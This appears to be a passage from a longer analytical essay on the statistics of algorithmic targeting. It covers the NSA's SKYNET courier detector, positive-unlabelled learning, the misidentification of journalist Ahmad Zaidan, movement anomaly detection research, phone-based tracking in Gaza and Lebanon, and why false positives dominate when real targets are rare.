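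The numbers taken from intelligence reports introduce other errors. A report about a courier may also contain the numbers of his brother, his landlord or the shop where he buys phone credit. Keeping only numbers with "interesting" travel would remove many of these, but it would also remove any real courier who travelled in an ordinary way and keep a landlord who travelled a lot. If the held-out test cases were still the original seven pairs, the improved result is good evidence that the added numbers helped the forest find couriers like those seven, but little evidence of how well it finds couriers who travel differently.

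### Learning without confirmed innocents

The analysts had some phones they believed belonged to couriers and millions they knew nothing about. They had none whose owners they had confirmed were not couriers. Training a classifier on data like this is called positive-unlabelled learning, where "positive" means a known case of whatever the classifier is looking for. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested.

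The simplest approach is to treat every unlabelled case as a negative one, as the NSA analysts did. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption, but it can work surprisingly well. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed when. Let *x* stand for a phone's features. Let *y* = 1 mean that the phone is a courier's, and *s* = 1 that it is one of the *known* couriers' phones. A classifier trained on known couriers against everyone else estimates P(*s* = 1 | *x*), the chance that a phone with those features belongs to a known courier. The agency wants P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the chance that it belongs to any courier. The two are related by

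P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*

where *c* is the share of all couriers who are already known.

A phone is a known courier's only if it belongs to a courier and the agency has identified that courier. So P(*s* = 1 | *x*) equals P(*y* = 1 | *x*) multiplied by the chance that the agency has identified a courier with features *x*. If that chance is the same number, *c*, for every courier, dividing both sides by *c* gives the formula.

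Suppose that one in 1,000 phones with a certain travel pattern belongs to a known courier, and that the agency knows one courier in 50. Then *c* is 0.02, and the chance that a phone with this pattern belongs to a courier is 0.001 / 0.02, or 5%. If the agency knew one courier in five, the chance would be only 0.5%. The travel pattern is the same in both cases, so analysts who don't know *c* can't tell how strongly to suspect the phone's owner.

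Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so when the formula holds, a classifier that wrongly treats all unlabelled phones as innocent still ranks phones correctly. This is a point in the NSA's favour, since its analysts wanted a ranked list.

Estimating *c* is harder. Elkan and Noto note that when known cases come from a separate source, the share of positive cases in the population cannot be estimated from the data. The NSA test was of this kind, because the analysts received the couriers' selectors separately from the random sample. Treating the couriers and all 55 million selectors as one data set would allow an estimate of *c*, but it would be an average of only seven scores, one for each known pair. Elkan and Noto also warn that decision trees generally don't produce accurate probabilities without further adjustment, so a score of 0.9 from a forest of them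 should not be read as a 90% chance that someone is a courier.

The formula assumes that the known cases are typical of all cases, which researchers call "selected completely at random". It fails if some couriers are easier to catch than others. The abstract of Bekker, Robberechts and Davis's *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) states that most positive-unlabelled data has this kind of bias, for instance because the known cases were the more obvious ones.

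The scores from a classifier trained on known couriers can partly reflect where the agency has been looking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of phones with travel pattern A and 5% of phones with pattern B belong to couriers. Pattern B runs through a city where the agency has good informants, so it has identified 20% of the couriers with that pattern but only 1% of those with pattern A. Known couriers' phones then make up 0.1% of the pattern A phones and 1% of the pattern B phones. A classifier trained on this data will score the pattern B phones ten times as high, although they are half as likely to belong to couriers.

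Bekker and Davis prove that a milder bias, in which the couriers who most resemble ordinary people are the least likely to be known, does not change the ranking. It does make the measured miss rate unreliable, because the analysts could measure misses only on couriers they already knew about, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to find. A detector that finds half of the known couriers might find far fewer of the others.

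The assumption is that a courier's features don't affect whether that courier enters the training data. The analysts broke it by selecting the extra training examples for their travel patterns, one of the main things the detector measured.

Correcting for such bias requires knowing, or assuming something about, how the known cases came to light. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for possible bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know its form. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes biased known cases as a particularly challenging setting. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) proposes a method that uses clustering to clean the data first, and gives the example of an online shop that learns what customers like from their ratings. Very active customers leave more ratings, so the shop's picture of a satisfied customer is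 skewed towards them.

The assumption that all the random selectors were innocent probably did less harm. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* explains that testing a classifier against unlabelled cases gives biased results, but analysts can correct them if they know the proportion of positives. If there were 1,000 couriers' phones among the 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two. If the detector caught one of them, the test would count a correct hit as a false alarm and make the detector look slightly worse than it was.

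Elkan and Noto tested their method on a database of proteins in which they had already found, by hand, the 348 positive cases among 4,906 unlabelled ones. The NSA could not check SKYNET in this way. The equivalent would have been to investigate a sample of high-scoring phones and find out who owned them and what those people did.

### Who was in the top 500

The analysts counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring, which it called "tasked" selectors. There were 21 in the top 500 and six in the top 100. Random selection would have found 0.64 and 0.13 on average, so the final detector found about 33 times as many as chance in the top 500 and 46 times as many in the top 100. The analysts wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track".

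This result is the best evidence in the slides that the detector found something real, because it comes from the whole population rather than from seven phones. But it is only evidence that the detector finds people who interest the NSA, which monitors people for many reasons. The random baseline implies that the agency was already monitoring about one phone in 780. If that share held across all 55 million, it was monitoring some 70,000 phones, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could have had.

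According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence. One entry read "Sikh Extremist". An intelligence officer who follows militants around Pakistan will travel much as they do, and the NSA may well have wanted to listen to him, but it makes little sense to count him as a success for a courier detector.

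The match may also be less independent than it looks. NSA analysts were already using travel patterns to look for suspicious phones, and they may have begun monitoring some of the 21 because of how they moved. Some of the numbers from the intelligence reports were probably under surveillance too. If the analysts left the phones the detector was trained on in the ranking, those phones would have scored highly for that reason. It is unclear whether the analysts removed them, so it is hard to say how much of the jump from five to 21 reflects a better detector.

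The agency was not monitoring the other 479 phones in the top 500. Some might have belonged to undiscovered couriers and others to bus drivers. The analysts reported that they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". Since the detector ranked phones largely by how they travelled, it would have put such phones at the top whether or not it could find couriers. The analysts treated a monitored phone as evidence that the method worked and an unmonitored one as a discovery, so either result counted in the method's favour, just as seeing rifles and not seeing them had both supported the Uruzgan drone crew's conclusion.

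The analysts called their results preliminary. They described the high number of monitored phones near the top as only "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the wild. The second presentation lists courier detection as one of several analytics and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* summarises a dispute among commentators about whether SKYNET's output ever led to drone strikes. SPYSCAPE, a spy-themed media company, says in *SKYNET* that it asked the NSA whether it was still using the programme and received no response.

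### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts devoted one slide to a single result to illustrate what the detector could do. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, they attributed the highest-scoring one to "PROB" (apparently "probably") Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded news network. Next to his photograph, the slide listed him as a "member of Al-Qa'ida", a member of the Muslim Brotherhood, and someone who "works for Al Jazeera".

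Zaidan, a Syrian national, had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, written a book about him, and received several of his recorded messages, which Al Jazeera broadcast. A man with a half-covered face handed him one cassette in 2002, and someone left another at the office gate in 2004. In December 2011, six months before the date on the slides, the network showed his documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan. He had interviewed Taliban fighters, officials and other journalists for it. A reporter doing that work would visit many of the places a courier visits.

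The slide also carried a number from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, a US government database of more than a million people with suspected links to terrorism. As The Intercept points out, this suggests that the government already had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The slides contain no evidence for the claim that he belonged to al-Qaeda. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, both declined to explain the claim, and the NSA also declined to answer detailed questions about SKYNET.

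So the case shows how a detector can appear to confirm an existing suspicion, but it cannot show that an algorithm turned an unknown journalist into a suspect. If officials had put Zaidan on the watch list because he kept meeting al-Qaeda's leaders, a high score for travelling like someone who meets them would add almost nothing, because both would come from the same journeys. Yet an analyst who saw the watch-list entry and the top score side by side could easily take them for two separate pieces of evidence. The analysts who made the slide took his place on the watch list as a sign that the detector worked. If the entry was wrong, they had counted a false positive as a success.

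The third description on the slide, that he worked for Al Jazeera, was a possible innocent explanation for the first. Someone at the agency knew his job and could have asked whether it accounted for the travel. The detector could not check this because none of its inputs recorded why a phone had gone to Peshawar.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept that he was a member of either organisation. In a written statement, he called it "an absurd distortion of the truth" to infer an affiliation from a journalist's contacts, call logs or sources. Peter Bergen, CNN's national security analyst, who had interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said he had known Zaidan for well over a decade and thought him "a first class journalist". Bergen said that Zaidan had access no Western reporter had, but that if spending time with al-Qaeda were grounds for suspicion, every reporter who had met its members would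 be a suspect. CPJ (2015) likewise objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism, and noted that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants.

US forces found letters in bin Laden's compound that mention Zaidan, and The Intercept quotes two from 2010. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to get the questions of "brother Ahmad Zaydan" for the planned documentary and to suggest the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks as a good date for it. He also wrote that al-Qaeda should not get involved in how the programme was run and that he did not want Zaidan to interview his family. In the other, he worried that someone might be tracking journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", perhaps with a chip hidden in their belongings. These read like instructions for handling a useful outsider, although a suspicious reader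 could take the word "brother" and the advice about timing as signs of membership. The letters don't prove that Zaidan was never a member, but they fit his account better than the NSA's label.

After the slides were published, ARY News' *Al-Jazeera's Islamabad Bureau Chief says reserves right to take legal action* (2015) quoted him as saying the allegations put his life "in clear and immediate danger". He left Pakistan for Qatar, and in 2017 he sued the US government.

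Since August 2025 Zaidan has been media adviser to Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. He still held the post a year later, when he toured the state news agency, as Eyon (2026) reported in *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch*. The appointment is not evidence of what he was doing in Peshawar and Lahore, though some readers may see it as support for the old label. He took the job thirteen years after the slides, under a president who had by then broken with al-Qaeda.

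## Anomaly: treating unusual movement as a sign of threat

SKYNET looked for people who resembled couriers the NSA already knew. Anomaly detection needs no examples of militants, because it learns what is normal for a person, place or population and flags behaviour that departs from it. In principle, it can therefore find a kind of threat that nobody has seen before. But it doesn't distinguish threats from other unusual behaviour, so it may flag a funeral or a new job as well as an ambush.

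The two methods can disagree about the same person. A courier who has driven one route every week for years resembles other couriers, but his trips are normal for him. The reporter in the earlier example visits the valley regularly, so her thirtieth trip would look normal against her own history. Her first trip would have stood out, and every trip would if the software compared her with her neighbours, who never go there.

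### How software learns what is normal

Software can use a person's past days to predict what their next day should look like. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) divides each day into time slots and labels each with an activity, such as home, work or shopping. It then uses a statistical method to find a few typical days that recur across the population. In an American travel survey it found six, including a nine-to-five worker's day, a student's day and a day at home. The software describes every real day as a mixture of these typical days, and uses a person's history to predict the mixture for a given date.

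The anomaly score measures how far the actual mixture is from the expected one:

score = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of a typical day in the actual mixture, *q* is its share in the expected mixture, and the sum runs over all the typical days. Suppose the software expects 70% working day, 25% leisure day and 5% day at home. If the actual shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the score is 0.03. If they are 10%, 10% and 80%, the score is 1.93, about 60 times as high. The score would be the same whether the person had gone into hiding or had flu.

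*TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can compare each person's visit to a place with other people's visits there at about the same time. Arriving at a warehouse at 3 a.m. looks less odd if a whole night shift arrives then too.

Azarijoo and colleagues mention an earlier detector that gives two scores, one for how far a person departs from their own regular visits and one for how far they depart from what is normal in the population. A nurse who always works nights would presumably score low on the first and high on the second, so the choice of baseline partly decides who gets flagged.

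### What the detectors find in tests

The US intelligence community has paid for much of the open research. Its research agency, IARPA, runs a programme called HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization). According to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), the programme aims to model how populations move around the globe and send alerts "when concerning anomalies emerge". IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) identifies the main obstacle as the lack of data sets in which the truly abnormal movements are known. HAYSTAC therefore simulates a city. One group of teams inserts particular movements into it, and another group tries to find them.

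*HAYSTAC* (2025), an IARPA fact sheet, sets the goals of detecting 80% of anomalous activity and generating activity so normal that detectors find only 10% of it. It says that IARPA will also judge the systems on false alarms but gives no target for them. Without a limit on false alarms, a detector could pass 80% by flagging everyone. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) reports a government-run test in four simulated settings, where nine detectors in most cases caught fewer than 40% of the inserted movements.

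The standard public test is also simulated, and IARPA funded it. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) simulates eight weeks of movements for 200,000 imaginary residents of Los Angeles. The first four weeks contain no anomalies, so that detectors can learn from them. In the last four, the researchers altered the routines of about 0.19% of the residents. One resident normally reaches an elementary school at 7:33 on a Thursday morning. In the altered version, the resident leaves home before 2 a.m., stays at a business called Silver Screen Sight and Sound from 2:28 a.m. to 1:19 p.m., and reaches the school at 2:01 p.m. The test measures whether software detects a rearranged routine like this one, which is unusual but not threatening.

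Anomalies are even rarer among visits than among people. *Back to Bayesics* (2024) counts 3,468 anomalous stays among 16.7 million in this data, or about one in 4,800.

Researchers usually report a detector's average precision, which is roughly the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of people who are anomalous, here 0.0019. Stanford and colleagues tried three detectors built for buses and taxis, and none did meaningfully better than guessing. A simple test of whether people visited each place as often as before scored 0.016.

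Detectors have since improved greatly. Hsu and colleagues' detector scored 0.58 per person, compared with 0.15 for the best rival they tested. It scored 0.20 per visit. If it produced as many false alarms as misses at its best threshold, about 35% of the people it flagged would have been normal, and it would have missed about 35% of the anomalous ones. Hsu and colleagues had also tuned it for the type of anomaly in each data set, which an intelligence agency looking for unfamiliar threats could not do.

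*Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a detector on labelled anomalies. The detector scored 0.65 on the Los Angeles data, by nearly the same measure, and a perfect 1.00 on detailed GPS tracks from a simulated Tokyo. But about 46% of the people in the Tokyo data were anomalous, so guessing would have scored about 0.46.

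| Simulated data | Detector | Score per person | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Visit-rate test (Stanford and colleagues) | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Los Angeles | Hsu and colleagues | 0.58 | About 0.002 |
| Los Angeles, fewer normal people | Rahman and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| Atlanta | Rahman and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Tokyo, stops only | Rahman and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.006 |
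| Tokyo, detailed GPS | Rahman and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Detectors did much worse on real people's movements than on simulated ones. Azarijoo and colleagues tested detectors on GPS records from 70 people, mostly in Beijing, made between 2007 and 2012. They replaced one day in each person's record with either a stranger's day or a different day from the same person's life, such as a weekend day in place of a weekday. Their detector scored a stranger's day higher than an ordinary day 71% of the time, and a day from the person's own life higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the simulated Los Angeles data, the same detector's rates were 89% and 79%. None of the nine detectors they compared had an average precision above 0.16 on the Beijing records.

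Even the Beijing anomalies were artificial, made by moving days of real data to where they didn't belong. Stanford and colleagues call accurate labelling of anomalies in large real data sets "nearly impossible". Rahman and colleagues explain that such labelling would require both sensitive location records and proof of what happened in each incident. They do not claim that their model's predictions alone are suitable for consequential decisions about individuals. The open research therefore shows that software can often find changes that researchers made to simulated lives, but not how often unusual movement turns out to be hostile. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence in secret, but they would have the same difficulty establishing who was innocent.

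### When war changes everyone's routine

A detector has to learn from a period of ordinary life, and there may not be one during a war. IARPA describes how most people flee a disaster or terrorist attack while first responders move in, how damaged roads force detours, and how civil unrest makes people put health and basic needs ahead of work and recreation. It hopes to use such disturbances to learn about events that nobody has observed directly. This is sensible, since a thousand people changing course at once is good evidence that something has happened, though it is poor evidence about any one of them.

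If analysts keep the peacetime baseline, almost everyone in a war zone becomes anomalous. *Back to Bayesics* describes a test set in which the anomalous people have a simulated disease that makes them eat more often, see less of their friends and stop going to work. The last two changes would be common in any city under bombardment. If analysts update the baseline, fleeing becomes normal, and people moving the other way stand out. They may be fighters, but they may also be ambulance crews, a man going back for his father, or a reporter driving towards the site of an air strike.

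Some methods can handle part of this. Azarijoo and colleagues model activities instead of places, and expect their detector not to flag someone who moves and resumes a similar routine elsewhere. But a displaced family whose workplace and school have closed has no such routine to resume. The researchers also suggest that missing days of data were one reason for the weak results in Beijing, and data from a war zone with power cuts would have many more missing days.

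The Israeli military's tracking of civilians in Gaza is an example of how these gaps can affect a map of civilians. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. It used a tool to track their departure, which Human Rights Watch examined in a 2024 question-and-answer document, drawing partly on reports by journalists who had seen the tool. A screen showed Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how much of its population had left. The tool followed more than a million phones, using cell towers and other surveillance data. Officers told the journalists that it informed what the military could do in each place and which types of weapons it would use.

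The tool compared the current population of each block with its normal population, rather than looking for suspicious individuals. Such a map is useful to an army that wants to spare civilians. But the tool could detect people only through working phones, and Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had run out of fuel, and the fighting had badly damaged the telephone network. Human Rights Watch warned that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians remained in an area and that they could therefore attack it.

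Suppose a block had 1,000 phones, the owners of 700 have left, and half of the remaining 300 phones have flat batteries. Only 150 phones would appear on the map, making the block look 85% empty when it is really 70% empty. Twice as many people would remain as the map shows. Shared phones can make the error worse, because a family of eight with one charged phone looks the same as a man living alone. The military could correct for both problems by estimating how many people each working phone represents, but that number would change with every power cut and every family that took in relatives.

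The baseline may have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, people's movements and the number of attacks. The organisation could not confirm what the military had used the data for, but the data resembled the journalists' descriptions of the tool.

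Displacement can also make individuals look suspicious. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a "target machine" much like Lavender, the system that reportedly rates Gaza's residents for suspected militancy. In the machine Sariel described, repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. If the military kept that criterion after October 2023, its own evacuation orders would have raised the ratings of the people who obeyed them. Analysts could also read a silent phone on the evacuation map as a sign that a civilian has left, but read the same silence in a personal file as a sign that someone is avoiding surveillance.

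### Departures from routine in Lebanon

Israel's targeting in Lebanon reportedly combines similarity matching with anomaly detection. In *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bulos writes that AI compares patterns in the data with the movements of people who are known threats or have appeared near flagged zones. It also analyses departures from a person's routine, and the results go into a "threat profile". Bulos interviewed a retired Lebanese general and an AI specialist who had worked with defence firms, but gives no source for this description, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's own slides are for SKYNET.

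The report centres on Ahmad Turmus, 62. An Israeli strike killed him in his car on 16 February 2026. He was a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of Talloosah, a village near the Israeli border. His family said he had once been a fighter but now did administrative work. Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. He switched off his smartphone the day before he died and left it behind the next day when he went to a council meeting in another village. Soon after he returned and switched it on, an Israeli officer rang and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with those around him.

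Turning off his phone probably did not make Turmus a target, though it was a departure from routine that software might well have flagged. He had told his family that the Israelis knew him, and one of his sons had been a Hezbollah fighter, so Israel very likely already had a file on him. Turning the phone back on may only have shown where he was. Bulos writes that an algorithm picked Turmus, but also that it is unclear what moved him from surveillance to the kill list.

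The military case for such software rests largely on speed. In a 2023 military article that Bulos quotes, an Israeli colonel said that a system could do in seconds what would once have taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. A slow answer may be useless against an enemy who moves often. But the colonel compared only how long the work took, and the system could be more or less accurate than the investigators.

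Some evidence on accuracy comes from Raven Sentry, a US system in Afghanistan that learned from reports of insurgent attacks going back to the 1980s and from other information, such as street lighting. Colonel Thomas Spahr of the US Army's War College wrote that by 2021 its predictions of where attacks would happen were right 70% of the time, about as often as human analysts'. But the system predicted places, not which people were threats. A commander can respond to a doubtful warning about a road by sending a patrol or closing the road for a day, so a mistake does much less harm than it would if the warning were about a person and the response were a missile strike.

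The AI specialist, whom Bulos does not name, objected that a system with flawed data would repeat its mistakes "faster and with more confidence". Vasja Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia, said that software can mistake relatives, propagandists and financiers for combatants because they communicate in similar ways. His objection applies mainly to flagging people by similarity. Anomaly detection endangers people whose lives have recently changed, and a system that uses both methods can flag either group.

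Badalic also asked where armed forces set the threshold between combatants and civilians. An anomaly score has no natural threshold between the two, because it measures only how unusual someone's movements are.

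## False positives: how many to expect, and why journalists are among them

Some people who are not militants will score above any threshold an agency sets. When militants are very rare, these false positives outnumber the real militants even if the detector is excellent. A reporter who covers militants may run a considerable risk of being misidentified, while a schoolteacher in Karachi who seldom leaves the city runs almost none.

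### From a false alarm rate to a number of phones

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of non-couriers it flags, and its miss rate is the share of couriers it fails to flag. An analyst looking at a flagged phone doesn't know whether it belongs to a courier, and so needs the precision, which is the share of flagged phones that do. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of the whole population who are couriers. These percentages are easy to confuse. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender would be far worse if it meant that 10% of all civilians were flagged than if it meant that 10% of the people flagged were misidentified.

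Bayes' rule connects the four quantities:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of the population who are couriers and get flagged. The denominator adds the share who get flagged by mistake.

In the NSA's tests, the first version of SKYNET's random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18%, and the last had a rate of 0.008%. Both missed half the known couriers. Across 55 million phones, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false positives. The table shows the precision for three guesses at the number of real couriers' phones.

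| Couriers' phones among 55 million | Couriers' phones flagged | Precision with 99,000 false positives | Precision with 4,400 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Nobody outside US intelligence knows which row is closest to the truth. Al-Qaeda's leaders were few and in hiding, so 10,000 couriers seems implausible. If there were 1,000 or fewer, at least about nine in ten flagged phones would have belonged to people who weren't couriers. The 4,400 figure is also a rough estimate, since chance in the NSA's sampling could easily have produced 2,750 or 6,050 instead.

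*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) states the same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that the detector flags a courier divided by the chance that it flags anyone else. For a flag to be right at least half the time, this ratio must be at least (1 − *b*)/*b*, which is about 55,000 when there is one courier per 55,000 phones. SKYNET's best ratio was 0.5/0.00008, or 6,250, which is too low by a factor of nearly nine.

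Pollanen studies the software that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violent crimes while awaiting trial. He puts its likelihood ratio at 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4, and with 3% of defendants committing such a crime, a "high risk" label is right about 11% of the time. SKYNET's likelihood ratio was some 1,500 times higher, yet with 1,000 couriers its flags would have been right about as often, because couriers were so much rarer than violent defendants. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores so that 0.9 means a 90% chance leaves the ratio unchanged, as long as everyone stays in the same order. Rescaling would therefore show an analyst how weak a flag was without making it stronger evidence.

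Schneier (2006) raised this objection before SKYNET existed. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, he imagined a system that scans a trillion calls, emails and purchases for ten terrorist plots and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would raise a billion false alarms for every real plot, and he concluded that even accurate systems are useless when plots are this rare. That conclusion is too sweeping, because his system judged every event separately, whereas SKYNET scored each phone on all its records together and had a measured false alarm rate more than a hundred times lower.

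### Moving the threshold

The NSA could have chosen a miss rate other than 50%. *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares the detection threshold to a control knob. Turning the knob all the way in one direction removes every false positive, but the detector may then flag nobody. Whether any setting in between is acceptable has to be tested, and the post suggests that governments could run the experiments and publish the results.

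The slides give each detector's error rates at only one setting. The next table estimates the rates at other settings by assuming that couriers' scores and everyone else's follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 50% miss rate corresponds to a 0.008% false alarm rate. It also assumes that 1,000 phones belong to couriers.

| Miss rate | Couriers' phones flagged | Other phones flagged | Precision |
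|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 348,000 | 0.3% |
| 25% | 750 | 53,000 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 75% | 250 | 240 | 51% |
| 90% | 100 | 12 | 90% |

Finding 900 couriers instead of 750 would add almost 2,000 false positives for each extra courier found. On these assumptions, an agency that accepted finding only one courier in ten could be right about nine in ten of the people it flagged.

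The estimates in the bottom rows are probably too optimistic. A bell curve implies that almost no innocent people have very high scores, but in certain occupations many may have them. Zaidan's phone had the highest score of all those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. A stricter threshold would still have flagged him, even as it excluded thousands of people who only slightly resembled couriers.

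### What a second source adds

Agencies can also raise precision by checking the flagged phones against other evidence. Suppose informants correctly name 80% of couriers and mistakenly name 2% of other people. Of the 500 couriers and 4,400 others above the threshold, they would name 400 couriers and 88 others, raising precision from 10% to 82%. If the country had only 100 couriers, precision would rise from about 1% to 31%. In both cases, the check would also increase the share of couriers the agency misses from half to 60%.

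This works only if the second source's errors are independent of the software's, so that an informant is no more likely to name an innocent person the software flagged than any other innocent person. Suppose the second source is instead a team of analysts who review where each phone has been, and who also recognise 80% of couriers. The software flagged the 4,400 innocent people because they travel like couriers, so the analysts might find 70% of them suspicious too. That would leave 400 couriers and 3,080 others, a precision of 11%. The review would barely improve precision, but everyone still on the list would now have two findings against them.

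Informants can also make the same mistakes as the software. A villager who sees a stranger visit a commander's house twice a month may report the stranger as a courier for the same reason the software did.

### The dispute over SKYNET's victims

The best-known version of these calculations appeared on the technology news site Ars Technica in February 2016. In *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) applied the 0.18% rate to 55 million people and calculated that 99,000 innocent people would be mislabelled as terrorists. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who has testified before war crimes tribunals.

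Ball said that if the NSA had tested its detector on the same records it used for training, its assessment of the detector was "completely bullshit". The slides don't show whether it did. If it did, and the true false alarm rate was ten times the reported 0.008%, only about 1% of flagged phones would belong to couriers, even if there were 1,000 couriers in the country. Ball also thought there were too few known couriers to train a random forest, and he expected it to miss couriers who behaved differently from the known ones.

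Grothoff and Porup also made a weaker criticism in the article, that drawing ordinary people at random breaks up their social networks, while the seven couriers, who came from one known cluster, stay connected, so the two groups look more different than they are. That would matter if the software had counted calls among the sampled phones. But the features that the slides describe, such as the number of towers a phone used, come from each phone's own records, and sampling doesn't change those. The shared cluster could still matter because its couriers may have similar habits, which would make it easier to find the seventh from the other six than to find a courier who works for someone else.

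The article's biggest leap was to infer deaths from flags. Grothoff and Porup cited an estimate by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. Even the lower figure for false positives, 4,400, exceeds the top of that range, so drone strikes cannot have killed everyone whom the detector would have wrongly flagged. SKYNET's errors could have killed thousands only if they caused at least half of the country's drone deaths over twelve years. To suggest that the programme had been running long enough, Grothoff and Porup pointed to a date on one set of slides, 8 January 2007, but that is the date of the NSA's classification manual and appears on many unrelated documents. Near the end of the article, they conceded that they did not know what happened after the software labelled someone.

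Critics replied along these lines within days. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, a post on a personal blog, endorsed three points from a Guardian article: the method is a normal way to sift a large data set, the phones it picks out are leads for tracking an organisation rather than likely targets, and the slides describe an experiment. Just Security also thought that officials probably did not use SKYNET alone to choose targets, and that such analysis was more likely one of several sources for human decisions.

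No published slide connects SKYNET's output to a strike, as critics have pointed out. But slides about testing a detector wouldn't be expected to list targets, so the lack of a reported strike is weak evidence that none occurred. The Intercept (2015) reported that, according to other Snowden documents, metadata analysis and phone tracking often play a part in identifying drone targets. It is therefore plausible that a flag sometimes contributed to a strike, but no public evidence identifies a particular case or supports a figure in the thousands.

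George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, made a more useful objection in the Ars Technica article itself. If analysts apply the detector only to people within two calls of a suspect, the base rate is much higher and fewer of the flags are wrong. Suppose 20,000 phones meet that condition and 500 of them belong to couriers. Even the older detector would then flag 250 couriers and about 35 others, a precision of 88%. The courier experiment instead scored all 55 million phones and ignored links to suspects. But the NSA's other presentation lists being "one or two hops" from a suspect among the things to look for in a suspicious traveller.

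Danezis's remedy has a weakness, because the 0.18% rate came from random Pakistanis, while the people within two calls of a suspect include his relatives, his business partners and the reporters who cover him. If the detector flagged 5% of the innocent people in that group, it would produce 975 false positives, and precision would fall to 20%.

Gerwitz objected instead that blaming the algorithm lets the people who use it off too lightly. If poor software were the problem, better software would solve it, but he would rather ask whether remote killing is right and whether officials properly consider the risk to innocent people. His point about responsibility is fair, but error rates still matter for answering his second question.

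#### When flags are only leads

The precision a system needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. The CITP post defends listening to ten innocent conversations if the eleventh reveals a crime that the police can then stop. That ratio is close to SKYNET's with 1,000 couriers. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is acceptable when the innocent lose privacy, but hardly anyone would accept it if ten innocent people were killed.

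The post suggests that treating flags as leads should also let an agency learn how often the software is wrong. Matt Austern objected in the comments that investigators can learn only which people still look guilty after a second look, and that investigators who trust the software will usually find something suspicious. So if an agency starts out believing that its false alarm rate is low, its investigations may seem to confirm that.

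Drone strikes make this worse. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) argues that the CIA often didn't know whom it had killed and wrote many of the dead off as "military aged males", so news of a mistake almost certainly never reached the NSA's software. This is an inference, since no document describes how the two agencies shared such results. If it is right, a reporter killed and recorded as a militant might also become one of the known cases used to train a later detector, making that detector more likely to flag other reporters.

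### Why reporters' phones look like couriers'

Reporters who cover armed groups, like couriers, travel to people in hiding and come back with what those people have told them. Jameel Jaffer, then of the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that reporters and human rights workers have to speak to some people their government would rather they avoided.

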